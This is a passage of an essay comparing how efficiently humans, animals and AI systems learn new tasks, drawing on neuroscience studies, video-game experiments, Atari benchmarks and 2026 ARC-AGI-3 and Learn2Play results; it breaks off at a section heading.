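Anna Ivanova and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, addressed this ambiguity for programming. They located the multiple-demand network and the language network in each volunteer, and compared how these networks responded to problems written in code and to the same problems written as English sentences. Some volunteers read Python and others read ScratchJr, a picture-based language for children. The multiple-demand network responded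 strongly to both kinds of code, on both sides of the brain. The language network responded strongly to the sentences but weakly or not at all to the code.

The programs were short, with a few loops and conditions, and the volunteers only had to read them. Writing or fixing code, or working with larger programs, may involve more of the brain. Ivanova and colleagues also leave open whether the language network helps while people are still learning. If it does, that would help explain why the Python learners' aptitude for languages predicted how fast they got through the lessons.

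Also in 2020, Yun-Fei Liu, Marina Bedny and colleagues scanned 15 experienced Python programmers as they read short functions and as they looked at scrambled ones. Compared with the scrambled code, the real code engaged a frontal and parietal network, mostly on the left. The same volunteers also solved logic problems, did algebra and read sentences. The response to code overlapped most with the response to logic, less with algebra and least with language.

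The programmers in these scans were already skilled, so the scans don't show learning. In a study published in 2025, Liu and Bedny scanned 22 students before and after their first programming course. Before the course the students read plain English descriptions of short algorithms, and afterwards they also read Python. The region that responded to Python after the course had already responded to the English descriptions before it. Even then, its pattern of activity had differed between algorithms that repeat a step ("for every item in the list, do this") and algorithms that choose between steps ("if this is so, do that").

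On this evidence, a student who learns about loops in Python is mostly learning a new way to write down an idea they already had, which ought to take few examples. Programming seems to reuse an older ability, but that ability is very general, so the finding doesn't count against a general capacity in the way that a dedicated "number region" might. Neuroscientists have found a likely counterpart of the multiple-demand network in macaques, which suggests that the network is older than our species. But the students were adults who had spent years following recipes, instructions and the rules of games, and the scans can't show how much of their grasp of "for every" and "if" they inherited and how much they had learned by the age of six.

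Brain scans show where activity occurs, but Sutskever's claim is about how connections change with experience. Two people could use the same region and still differ tenfold in how much they learn from each example. Imaging does provide evidence that learners draw on older abilities, because the relevant prior is visible in scans taken before the first lesson.

A defender of Sutskever's view could answer that reusing old abilities so readily is what he means by learning well. Pretrained models also contain the ideas of repetition and choice, and more mathematics than any student has read, yet developers still had to drill them on many problems. If people are better at finding the old knowledge that a new task needs, that might be a property of their learning algorithm. This is a fair reply, but it changes the argument. The evidence for it would have to come from comparing people and models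 that know similar things, and how recently people invented algebra would no longer matter.

### Did people make these subjects easy to learn?

People designed mathematical notation and programming languages for other people, so how easily someone learns one may depend as much on its design as on the learner. Prat and colleagues point out that Python marks the structure of a program with indentation, much as English marks paragraphs, and uses words such as "not" and "is" where other languages use symbols.

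The design of a programming language can make a large difference to beginners. In 2011 Andreas Stefik, Susanna Siebert and colleagues gave people with no programming experience a few small tasks in one of three languages. Those who used Perl, a widely used professional language, were not significantly more accurate than those who used a language whose symbols the researchers had picked at random. Those who used Quorum, which its designers had based on studies of what beginners find intuitive, did better than both groups.

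Writing systems vary in the same way. Philip Seymour, Mikko Aro and Jane Erskine reported in 2003 that Finnish children could read 98% of common words correctly near the end of their first year at school, while Scottish children managed 34%. The Scottish children were younger, but the main reason is probably that spelling is almost perfectly regular in Finnish and much less so in English. The gap is therefore not good evidence that Finns have a better learning algorithm.

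People rely on vision in algebra more than it seems. We write *a* + *bc* with the *b* and *c* touching, which makes them look like a unit. In 2007 David Landy and Robert Goldstone varied the spacing of such expressions and found that people made more mistakes when the addition was spaced to look like the first step, even though every participant knew that multiplication comes first. Algebraic notation has survived centuries of use, so it probably contains many such aids.

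Programmers in the 1940s and 1950s managed without any of this, which supports Sutskever's argument. They wrote in numerical codes that suited the machine rather than people, and some became extremely good at it. The choice of language also seems to make little difference over a whole university course. A 2014 review of published results, which Simon and colleagues summarise, concluded that pass rates did not depend on the language taught and had not improved over time. If programming were easy only because its languages had become friendlier, pass rates should have risen.

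Besides notation, students have to learn facts that people didn't design, such as which numbers are prime. So good design probably explains some of the speed of learning, particularly in the first hours, but less of the ability to go on to difficult material.

### The skills that nobody learns

The sample is also biased, because we only call something a skill if some people have managed to learn it. If nobody can learn a task, no school teaches it, nobody earns a living from it, and nobody lists it next to algebra as an example of what humans can learn. A survey of human skills will therefore make people look like good general learners even if they are good at learning only a narrow range of things.

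People stay poor at some simple tasks, such as identifying tones that differ only in pitch. In experiments from the 1950s, listeners learned a number for each tone and had to give that number when they heard it. They became unreliable beyond about five or six tones, and practice helps little unless the listener has perfect pitch. A program that measures frequency can do the task after one example of each tone.

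Memory for arbitrary material has similar limits. In 1980 Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student who practised repeating strings of digits for more than 230 hours over about a year and a half. His span rose from 7 digits to 79. He was a keen runner and had learned to hear the digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a good time for a mile. When the researchers switched to letters, his span fell back to about six.

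Pigeons have done better than people at the Monty Hall problem. A prize lies behind one of three doors. The player picks a door, the host opens another that has nothing behind it, and the player may then stay or switch. Switching wins two times in three. In 2010 Walter Herbranson and Julia Schroeder had pigeons and students play repeatedly for rewards. After a month of daily sessions the pigeons switched on almost every trial, while the students, after 200 rounds, still switched only about two-thirds of the time. The pigeons had far more practice, but the students understood the rules from the start, and that may have hurt them. Most people feel certain that two closed doors must be equally likely, and 200 rounds may be too little evidence to overcome that prior.

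These examples fit the idea that people learn quickly when they can use something they already know, such as running times, and slowly when they can't or when their existing idea is wrong. They don't explain away the gap between people and machines. If a student needs fewer examples than a model to learn the same algebra, the student is the more efficient learner of algebra, whatever the reason algebra is taught.

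People built algebra and programming, kept the parts they could teach and passed them on. This selection weakens the inference from people being better at these subjects to people having "better machine learning, period". The narrower claim that people learn unusually well from few examples on the kinds of problem they like to pursue would survive this objection. But it leaves open whether the advantage comes from the learning algorithm or from the fit between those problems and the minds that chose them.

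## How fast do people learn when prior knowledge stops helping?

If people learn algebra or driving quickly because the task fits what they already know, they should learn more slowly when an experimenter changes the task so that it no longer fits. Any lead over machines that remains might come from a better learning algorithm, as in the invented example where scrambling the task cut people's lead from 25-fold to fivefold. Experiments of this kind mostly use video games, because a programmer can change a game's appearance without changing its rules.

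### Hiding what the pictures mean

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game in which the player walks along platforms, climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, and takes a key to a door. Each fatal mistake sends the player back to the start. The researchers asked people to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, but did not tell them the goal. They then made altered versions with the same layout and shortest route, most of which removed one thing that players could normally rely on, and recruited 120 new players online for each.

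| Version of the game | What no longer helped | Average minutes to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing hidden | 1.8 |
| Screen turned on its side | Expecting things to fall downwards | about 3 |
| Arrow keys reversed | Habits about what each key does | about 3 |
| Ladders that need an odd sequence of keys | Knowing how to climb a ladder | 3.6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | Knowing what a key or a spike is | 4.3 |
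| Empty space filled with platform-like textures | Seeing where one can stand or climb | 4.7 |
| Meanings swapped, such as ice cream for spikes | Trusting what a picture suggests | 6.1 |
| As with the textures, but every platform and ladder looks different | Assuming that things that look alike behave alike | 7.6 |
| Platforms covered in blocks, most of them dummies | Seeing which things are objects | 7.7 |
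| All cues about objects hidden at once | All the knowledge about objects above, except how to use them | 20 |

In the last version, players died about 40 times on average, compared with about 3 in the original, and moved almost at random. Many said they could solve the game only by memorising it. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute figure probably understates how hard the game was, because it covers only the people who kept going.

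Specific knowledge mattered less than general assumptions. When plain blocks replaced the key and the door, only 42 of 120 players reached the key first, compared with nearly everyone in the original game. The blocks still stood out, so players could try each one to find out what it did. Adding dummy blocks removed that advantage. Dubey and colleagues point out that the most useful assumptions are also those infants acquire earliest. Babies treat objects as connected wholes at about two months, group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise particular objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. With so few points to compare, the match could be a coincidence.

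Swapping the meanings slowed players down more than hiding the meanings did, so wrong expectations can be worse than none. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed the rewards hidden in the empty space nearby. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

The altered games might simply have been harder to look at, so Dubey and colleagues also tested a reinforcement-learning program on them. The program played a smaller game because the full one was too large for it. Since the game gives a reward only at the end, the program also earned a reward for reaching situations it could not yet predict, a form of artificial curiosity. Hiding meanings, objects or places to stand made no significant difference to how long it took. It needed nearly twice as many moves when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike.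 Dubey and colleagues attributed this to its convolutional network, which has a built-in assumption about visual similarity that people share.

People also played a simple version of the game that the program could manage, which allows a rough comparison. They finished it in just under a minute, with about 3,000 action inputs. That count must include every instant that a player holds a key down, since nobody presses 50 keys a second. The program needed about 4 million inputs, or 1,300 times as many. When the researchers redrew this game to hide what objects were and what players could do with them, people needed 6,500 inputs and the program still needed about 4 million, or about 600 times as many. In the larger game, hiding every cue about objects slowed people elevenfold. If it did the same here, people would need about 33,000 inputs, and the program would need 120 times as many.

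That last step applies a result from one game to another, so it is only a rough guide. By this estimate, knowledge about objects accounts for about a third of the gap, measured in doublings. The human learning algorithm can't account for all the rest, because players of the hardest version could still use a good deal of what they already knew, such as that things fall downwards and that the left key moves the figure left. Dubey and colleagues add that people expect that games have goals and that moving up and to the right usually means progress.

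### Giving a program human assumptions

The opposite test is to give a machine the assumptions that people bring. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) collected 90 simple games in the style of old Atari games, each with four to six levels, and had 20 people play each one. Players were told which keys worked and asked to try to figure the game out. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, and the colours changed from player to player, so players could not tell what an object did from its appearance. People still typically learned a game in a few minutes, or several hundred moves.

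The program EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent) received a list of objects, their positions and their collisions, so it did not have to interpret an image. It also had built-in assumptions about games. It assumed that all objects of one colour behave alike, and that each kind stands still, flies in a line, moves at random, or chases or avoids something. Under these assumptions, objects affect one another only when they touch, and a touch has one of 14 kinds of effect, such as destroying an object or adding it to the player's collection. A game ends when the number of some kind of object reaches zero.

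Within those limits, EMPA uses Bayes' rule to rate possible rulebooks by how well they explain what has happened so far. It plans moves that cause collisions that have not yet occurred, because those reveal the most about the rules. It then uses the most probable rulebook as a simulator to search for a winning sequence of moves, breaking a distant goal into nearer ones.

EMPA starts by treating every rulebook as equally likely. A game with ten kinds of object has more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible rulebooks, so finding the right one takes about 125 bits, more than any of the puzzles discussed earlier required. But a single collision can distinguish between 14 possible effects, providing nearly 4 bits, and watching how an object moves provides more. A few hundred moves can therefore be enough to find the right rulebook. EMPA's prior is still strong, because the rulebooks allow only a tiny fraction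 of the ways a screen of coloured blocks could change.

The researchers scored learners by multiplying the share of levels they completed by the number they completed per move. EMPA scored within a factor of ten of people on 79 of the 90 games, and beat them on roughly two-thirds. DDQN, a standard neural-network program for Atari games, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game where the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 moves, about as fast as the median person. DDQN took 250,000 moves to win two levels and got no further in a million. People usually finished a game within 1,000 moves, at which point DDQN was still moving at random.

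Human speed on these games therefore doesn't require an undiscovered learning principle, because known methods are enough if the assumptions are right. The assumptions were not enough on their own, though. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced EMPA's deliberate exploration with random moves, or removed parts of its planning, it failed to win even one level in many games. It isn't obvious whether the exploration belongs to the algorithm or the prior, because "touch what you haven't touched yet" is a good policy only for a learner who assumes that touching things matters.

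EMPA also had an advantage over people. Its designers wrote its assumptions in the same description language as the games, so the right answer was almost always among its candidates. People had to allow for far more possibilities and did nearly as well, which supports Sutskever's view unless years of playing other games had already narrowed the possibilities for them. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work in environments that fit the program's assumptions less closely, and where people's own assumptions come from.

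### One brain, easy and hard tasks

An experimenter can also keep the learner the same and change the task. Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, gave ten thirsty, untrained mice free run of a dark maze for a night. Each path forked six times, leading to 64 dead ends, one of which had a water spout. All ten mice found the water within about half an hour, and after around ten rewards they could get there efficiently. Late in the night, about three-quarters of their trips took the shortest route, sometimes in only two seconds.

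At each of the six junctions a mouse can go left, go right or turn back, so knowing the route is worth 6 × log₂3, or about 9.5 bits. In a popular laboratory task, a mouse turns a small wheel left or right according to where a light appears. This is about one bit of knowledge, yet a mouse needs thousands of trials and never becomes very reliable. Taking the round figures that Rosenberg and colleagues use:

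labyrinth: 10 bits ÷ 10 rewards = 1 bit per reward

wheel task: 1 bit ÷ 5,000 rewards = 0.0002 bits per reward

The mouse learns 5,000 times as much from each reward in the labyrinth. The paper's summary gives a more cautious figure of 1,000 times. Its comparison of learning per hour gives 6,000 times, but that figure seems to include the hours between training sessions.

Counting only rewards underestimates experience, however. A mouse in the labyrinth makes about 2,000 decisions an hour and also learns from the ones that lead nowhere. Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, modelled mice in a similar three-dimensional maze and concluded that much of the learning happens before the first reward. If a mouse learns 10 bits from an hour's 2,000 decisions, it learns 0.005 bits from each. In the wheel task, it takes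 about 10,000 trials to learn 1 bit, or 0.0001 bits a trial. The ratio between the tasks then falls to 50, which is still a large difference within one species.

People show a similar range. In *Learning, fast and slow* (2022), Meister, a co-author of both maze studies, compares tasks across species by the bits learned per trial. A child who learns to point to the kangaroo in a book with 26 animals gains 4.7 bits, and children often pick up a new word after a few encounters. A professional golfer who hits 100 balls a day for five years gains roughly 11 bits of accuracy for one type of shot, or about 0.00006 bits a swing. That is a lower estimate, because golfers practise more than one shot, and much of what they learn is muscular precision.

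Meister's first explanation for the slow tasks is Bayesian. A mouse has no reason to believe that a light on a screen is related to turning a wheel. If it considers the idea 1,000 times less plausible than a link between a smell and food, it should need evidence 1,000 times as strong. That is right, but odds of 1,000 to 1 amount to only 10 bits. If each trial carried even a tenth of a bit, the mouse would need another 100 trials, not another 5,000. So implausibility alone can't explain the slowness. The mouse must also be getting very little information from each trial. Meister suggests that coincidences, such as an itch just before a few rewards, compete for its attention.

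Meister also suggests that animals may learn a link between events quickly when the brain already has nerve cells that respond selectively to those events, and slowly when it first has to develop them. Genes or earlier experience could supply such cells. On this account, the mouse is partly building the prior it lacked during its weeks of wheel training.

The mice do seem to have started with knowledge that helped them in mazes. All 19 mice in the labyrinth study, thirsty or not, had nearly the same turning probabilities as one another at junctions, and Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that these habits are innate. In *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice*, mice quickly learned the layout of a new arena by exploring it, but did not have to learn the value of the different escape routes. Zheng and colleagues found that mutant mice without a neocortex or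 hippocampus, which researchers usually credit with rapid learning, still solved the maze and remembered it for weeks. They took longer because they explored less efficiently.

So a learner can be very fast on one task and very slow on another, and a thousands-fold difference in learning speed between a person and a machine on some task does not by itself show that they learn in different ways. But Meister thinks the brain probably uses different mechanisms for fast and slow learning. If so, the mice may have used different algorithms for different tasks, and the comparison controls for the brain but not for the algorithm.

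### Two hours of Atari from scratch

Some programs now learn Atari games from about as much play as a person gets. The usual test covers 26 games and allows 100,000 moves in each, which comes to about two hours of real-time play. The programs start with random parameters. Researchers put the scores on a common scale:

(program's score − random player's score) ÷ (person's score − random player's score)

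A result of 1 equals the human score, and 0 is no better than pressing buttons at random.

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first program whose mean and median scores across the games beat the human level after two hours of play. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) improved it. Before each move, the new version tries out possible sequences of moves inside its learned model of the game, then trains itself to choose the moves this search found best. On a scale where 1 is the human score, its mean across the 26 games was 2.43 and its median 1.29, and it beat the human score in 15 of them.

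Its results are uneven. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, it scored 400 against a human score of 30.5. In *Private Eye*, a detective game, it scored 100 against nearly 70,000. It reached only 5% of the human level in *Seaquest*, 6% in *Chopper Command* and 10% in *Amidar*. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, it scored zero. The road was not too difficult to cross, since several weaker programs scored above 20, not far from the human score of 29.6. Points come only when the chicken reaches the far side, and the program probably didn't get there often enough to learn that crossing earned points.

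The human scores are a fair but modest standard, far below the world records. According to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), they come from professional players, and *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes them as the result of two hours' play. The test measures the score after two hours, not the speed of learning at the start, so a program with perfect reflexes can make up for a slow first hour. Still, the professionals brought a lifetime of seeing, moving and playing to those two hours, and a program with no prior experience beat them in more than half the games.

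Newer programs have improved little on this. *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) reports a program that learns a world model but doesn't search ahead before moving, which averaged 1.62 and beat people in 12 games. Later in 2025, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* still named EfficientZero V2 as the best. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, combined the estimates of five networks and scored 0.96, against 0.84 for one network of the same kind. These figures average only the middle half of the results, so we can't compare them directly with the others. Making the single network about five times larger lowered its score to 0.72. Broad training doesn't guarantee success at these games. In *AtariBench* (2026), programs trained on one game ranked first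 in 14 of 16 games against general-purpose models that take in images and text.

These results support Sutskever in one respect. DQN, DeepMind's 2015 Atari program, needed 500 times as much play as the first EfficientZero to reach a similar average score. Neither program had played the games before, so better learning methods account for most of the difference. DQN was not designed to use little data, and researchers have had years to adjust later programs to these 26 games, which indirectly builds in some knowledge of them. Even so, learning algorithms can evidently differ by a factor of hundreds in how much data they need, which makes it more believable that the brain's algorithm is better still.

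Feigenbaum and colleagues note that the set of 26 games excludes any that need advanced exploration or memory. *Montezuma's Revenge*, the model for Dubey and colleagues' platform game, is not among them. The test therefore omits the kind of game where people benefit most from knowing that objects are worth investigating.

### The same lessons for people and transformers

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, gave people and small transformers the same puzzle. Seven pictures and seven digits alternate around a circle, and a picture in the middle matches one of the seven. The right answer is the digit three steps clockwise from the match. The researchers didn't explain this rule, but they showed people the right answer after each attempt. People could either work out the rule or memorise which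 digit went with each picture.

The researchers varied how often pictures were repeated. When all 150 training trials used different pictures, people later got 86% right on new pictures, which is possible only by using the rule. When a single picture filled 139 of the 150 trials, they got only 17% right on new pictures, but 97% on trials they could solve only from memory. Transformers showed the same pattern, and both switched from the rule to memory at about the same degree of repetition. With a mixture of varied and repeated pictures, 17 of 50 people and 31 of 50 transformers learned to use both the rule and memory.

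The order of the examples affected people and transformers differently. People who saw the varied pictures before the repeated ones used the rule better than people who saw them in the reverse order, and were no worse at memorising. Transformers learned whichever strategy the first half favoured, then lost it as they learned the other. The benefit for people was modest, since no other pair of orderings differed significantly, but the transformers' forgetting was severe. This forgetting reflects a difference in how the two learn, because both saw the same kinds of examples and the transformers had already mastered the strategy they lost.

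The number of examples is much harder to interpret. Each person had 120 or 150 training trials, depending on the experiment, while the transformers trained on 640,000 sequences (5,000 rounds of 128), more than 4,000 times as many. But the researchers fixed the length of training in advance, and the transformers may have learned the task much sooner. The transformers also started with random parameters, whereas people already knew what it means for two pictures to match. The instructions told people that the rule was "100% deterministic", which ruled out many possibilities before the first trial. Meister writes that a teacher can raise the prior for an arbitrary idea to 100% just by talking about it.

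### Why some prior knowledge always remains

How much of people's lead over programs remains depends on how often the learner gets feedback. In games that award points frequently, such as *Breakout*, programs that start with no prior knowledge can catch up with people in two hours of play. When feedback is rare, people still learn perhaps a hundred times faster than the 2017 curiosity program, even when they can't use most of what they know about objects, if the estimate from Dubey's games is roughly right. A better program might narrow that lead, though EfficientZero V2's failure at *Freeway* suggests that an efficient learner can still make no progress if it doesn't know what to look for.

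Some of that hundredfold difference must still come from prior knowledge. Someone playing a masked game already expects it to have a solution, the keys to do something, the screen to show a place, and whatever worked a minute ago to work again. An experimenter could break these expectations one by one, but a game that broke all of them would be close to a random draw from all possible games, and by the no-free-lunch theorems, no learner does better than any other on those on average. Chollet does not subtract the most general assumptions, because he counts them as part of intelligence.

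Masking can also make people look like worse learners than they are. A platform covered in meaningless blocks is hard to remember, and some players said they had to memorise the game, which is hardly a burden for a program with exact recall. The elevenfold slowdown in the fully masked game is therefore probably due to the limits of human memory as well as the loss of priors.

None of these experiments used mathematics or programming, the two skills Sutskever bases his case on. Disguising algebra would be harder than disguising a game. An experimenter could replace the symbols with invented ones, but a student who worked out that one squiggle means "plus" could again use everything they knew about addition. If the experimenter changed the rules too, that knowledge wouldn't help, but the student would no longer be learning algebra.

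## Do trained AI models now learn new tasks from as few examples as people?

The programs that needed hundreds of times as much play as people to learn disguised video games started with random parameters. Pretrained models are a fairer comparison because, like people, they bring a great deal of knowledge to a new task. Until the summer of 2026, people easily beat these models at unfamiliar games. By November, models from three companies were learning those games in about as many moves as people, or fewer.

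### Games without instructions

The games come from *ARC-AGI-3*, a test of 135 small games that the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Each turn, the player presses one of a few keys, clicks a square or undoes a move. Nothing changes until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. ARC Prize tells people and models which actions are available, but not what the actions do or how to win.

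The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Players can still rely on very general knowledge, such as that objects persist and collide, that shapes have symmetries and that some things pursue goals. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine rules from earlier ones. To keep the games different from one another, the designers treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and be no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

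ARC Prize brought 486 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco and paid them for 90-minute sessions. About ten people tried each game, once each, and a typical attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize calls the games "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least two testers finished each one. The counts in its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%, for the 25 public games, which are easier than the others. All ten people who tried one public game finished it, while only 2 of 14 finished another.

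Models earn a score for each level they complete:

level score = (moves by the median person ÷ moves by the model)²

The median covers only the people who completed that level, so it describes a fairly capable player. A model that takes twice as many moves scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, a model that matches the median on the first four levels but never finishes the fifth gets 10/15 of the marks, or 67%. Thinking between moves doesn't lower the score, so the score measures how much experience of a game the learner needs.

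ARC Prize revised this scoring rule in April. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original version, in which the baseline was the second-best of ten people and no level could score more than 100%. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could ruin a good player's score, and a player who beat the baseline almost everywhere could finish below 100% because of one weak level. ARC Prize therefore moved the baseline to the median and raised the cap to 115%.

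It reported that the change added about half a percentage point to scores, but the models it had tested were then scoring below 1%. The choice of baseline matters much more for models near human level. If the second-best person needs 20% fewer moves than the median person, a model that matches the median scores 100% under the new rule, compared with 64% under the old one.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

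| Month in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), the best at launch under the revised rule | 0.5% |
| May | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.4% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), standard set-up | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's own context management | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 97.7% |
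| November | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 99.1% |
| November | GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 100% |

In the spring, prior knowledge often misled the models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 recordings of play. In the most common failure, a model identified what a key did but did not turn the observation into a rule it could plan with. Models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted moves testing the wrong ideas. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 moves despite misunderstanding what clicking did, then kept the same mistaken idea on the second level and never recovered.

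The July scores led to a dispute about memory. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize credited Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning and noted that the model wrote equations for how shapes reflected. But the standard set-up passed only a model's visible reply from one turn to the next, so GPT-5.6 Sol's hidden reasoning was lost after every move. OpenAI reran the test, keeping that reasoning and summarising older parts of the game instead of cutting them off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports the result and ARC Prize's reply that fair comparisons need the same set-up for every model.

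ARC Prize later began to report scores from both set-ups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at the "low" reasoning setting, Astra scored 17.5% in the standard set-up and 98.0% with OpenAI's context management. With extended reasoning switched off, it still scored 96.7% under OpenAI's context management. Astra therefore scored lower in the standard set-up mostly because it lost its own working. People in the testing centre could remember their thoughts from a minute earlier, so OpenAI's set-up is arguably the closer match to the human test.

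With its context intact and reasoning at the maximum, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. It kept notes in its own shorthand on where objects were, how long each mechanism was and which moves to make next. In another set-up, where it could run code, it wrote separate programs for one maze game to find its way, fight guards and predict patrols. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need many more exploratory moves than people, even on games they could solve.

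The November figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not state the set-up for each score, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* allows either set-up. The same list shows that not every model learns this way. In the autumn, xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10%, a DeepSeek model 6% and Meta's Muse Spark Open 0.4%, so broad training on text is evidently not enough by itself.

### Costs and limits

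Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. Human testers cost about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, so the model was about 27 times as expensive. ARC Prize points out that most of a tester's fee pays for their time, and estimates that the electricity to match a brain's energy use would cost 0.067 cents a game. The higher cost doesn't count against Astra's sample efficiency, which concerns data, but it does suggest that Astra uses far more computation on each move than people do. Some of its efficiency with data may come from using so much computation.

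ARC Prize calls the result a milestone but not proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. The games are small, their rules never vary by chance, and each has a fixed goal. The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he took Astra's notes as vindication. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

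Practice on similar games could also explain Astra's score. ARC Prize believes that developers' models had trained, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of puzzles like those in its first two tests. Its evidence includes a Gemini 3 model that used the test's number code for colours, although nobody had given it that code. For *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers made the hidden games different from the public ones, and Astra's score comes from the hidden games. If Astra had practised on thousands of similar games, it would have had strong expectations about what such games are like. It would still have had to work out each game's rules within a few dozen moves, and many of the human testers had presumably played a lot of video games too.

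### How do ordinary people compare?

Two independent studies measured more of the human range. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used games of the kind that EMPA, the program with built-in assumptions about games, had learned quickly. Each of 32 people played six of twelve games in a brain scanner, with every object drawn as a coloured square. Each game had nine levels, and players had one minute per level. Eight reasoning models from the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek played from text that listed the colours and positions of objects, and kept a record of everything they had seen and thought.

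People won 75% of the levels. The models won between 11% and 65%, EMPA won 64%, and a standard neural-network program that started from scratch won 28%. The models came much closer to people in speed. Botos and colleagues counted the moves each learner made before its first win and measured how far the distribution of those counts was from the human one, on a logarithmic scale where 0 means identical. The models scored between 0.28 and 0.65, EMPA scored 0.49, and the two programs trained from scratch scored more than 3.

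These speeds cover only levels that the learner eventually won. Together with the solve rates, they fit ARC Prize's observation that frontier reasoning models tend either to find the rules about as fast as a person or not to find them at all. Failures were still common among these eight models, which were weaker than Astra.

The conditions were not quite equal. The models' instructions included a general description of such games and hints about discovering rules. People had to play in real time and moved on after a minute whether they had won or not, which probably lowered their 75%. After a first win, people needed a median of 32 moves to win the same level again, while the models needed between 45 and 88. Some models repeated their winning route, detours included, though this was rare in the DeepSeek models. The models' internal activity predicted the players' brain activity about ten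 times better than the internal activity of the programs trained from scratch did. The researchers cleared the model's memory before each prediction, so this result is about how a model represents a game, not how it learns one.

The second study, *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), made prior knowledge misleading by using 20 text games with novel or counterintuitive rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Players know the goal and the available actions but must discover the rules over five attempts, or ten for the five hardest games. Scores are percentages of a reference score, which is the best possible score for most of the games.

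| Learner | Average of best scores across the games | Average improvement per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Best student on each game | 84.3 | 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | 81.8 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent | 80.1 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 5.9 |
| Best five students on each game | 75.1 | 4.6 |
| All students | 43.6 | 2.7 |

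Li and colleagues correctly conclude that the top human players outperform the best agent, but this result depends heavily on how they chose the players. Between 21 and 30 college students tried each game, and the researchers picked the one with the highest peak score. The top human score of 84.3 may therefore combine up to twenty different people chosen after the fact, some of whom were probably lucky. An agent's score is the average of its peaks in three independent trials, with no such selection. The average student scored below every agent tested except GPT-5 Mini running in OpenCode. Agents could use code, which helped them in games that required calculation, but students could not. Some students also stopped investigating in later attempts.

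The best students seem to have learned differently from the agents. On games that stayed the same from one attempt to the next, the top three students repeated less of their previous attempt than agents built on Opus 5. After a setback, these students set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, against 22% for the agents, though the human figure is based on only 39 setbacks. One agent tried to fuse two gems, failed, and wrote itself a rule against a whole class of fusions, including one that would have worked. Agents can therefore hurt their performance by generalizing too broadly from a single example.

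Li and colleagues also changed the characters or layouts between attempts while keeping the rules the same. Claude Sonnet 5's improvement per attempt fell from 4.9 points to 2.2, while Opus 5's fell only from 4.1 to 3.5. In a game about choosing dishes for a king, a weak agent kept choosing the same menu position after the menu changed, but Opus 5 worked out what the king liked.

### A language from one book

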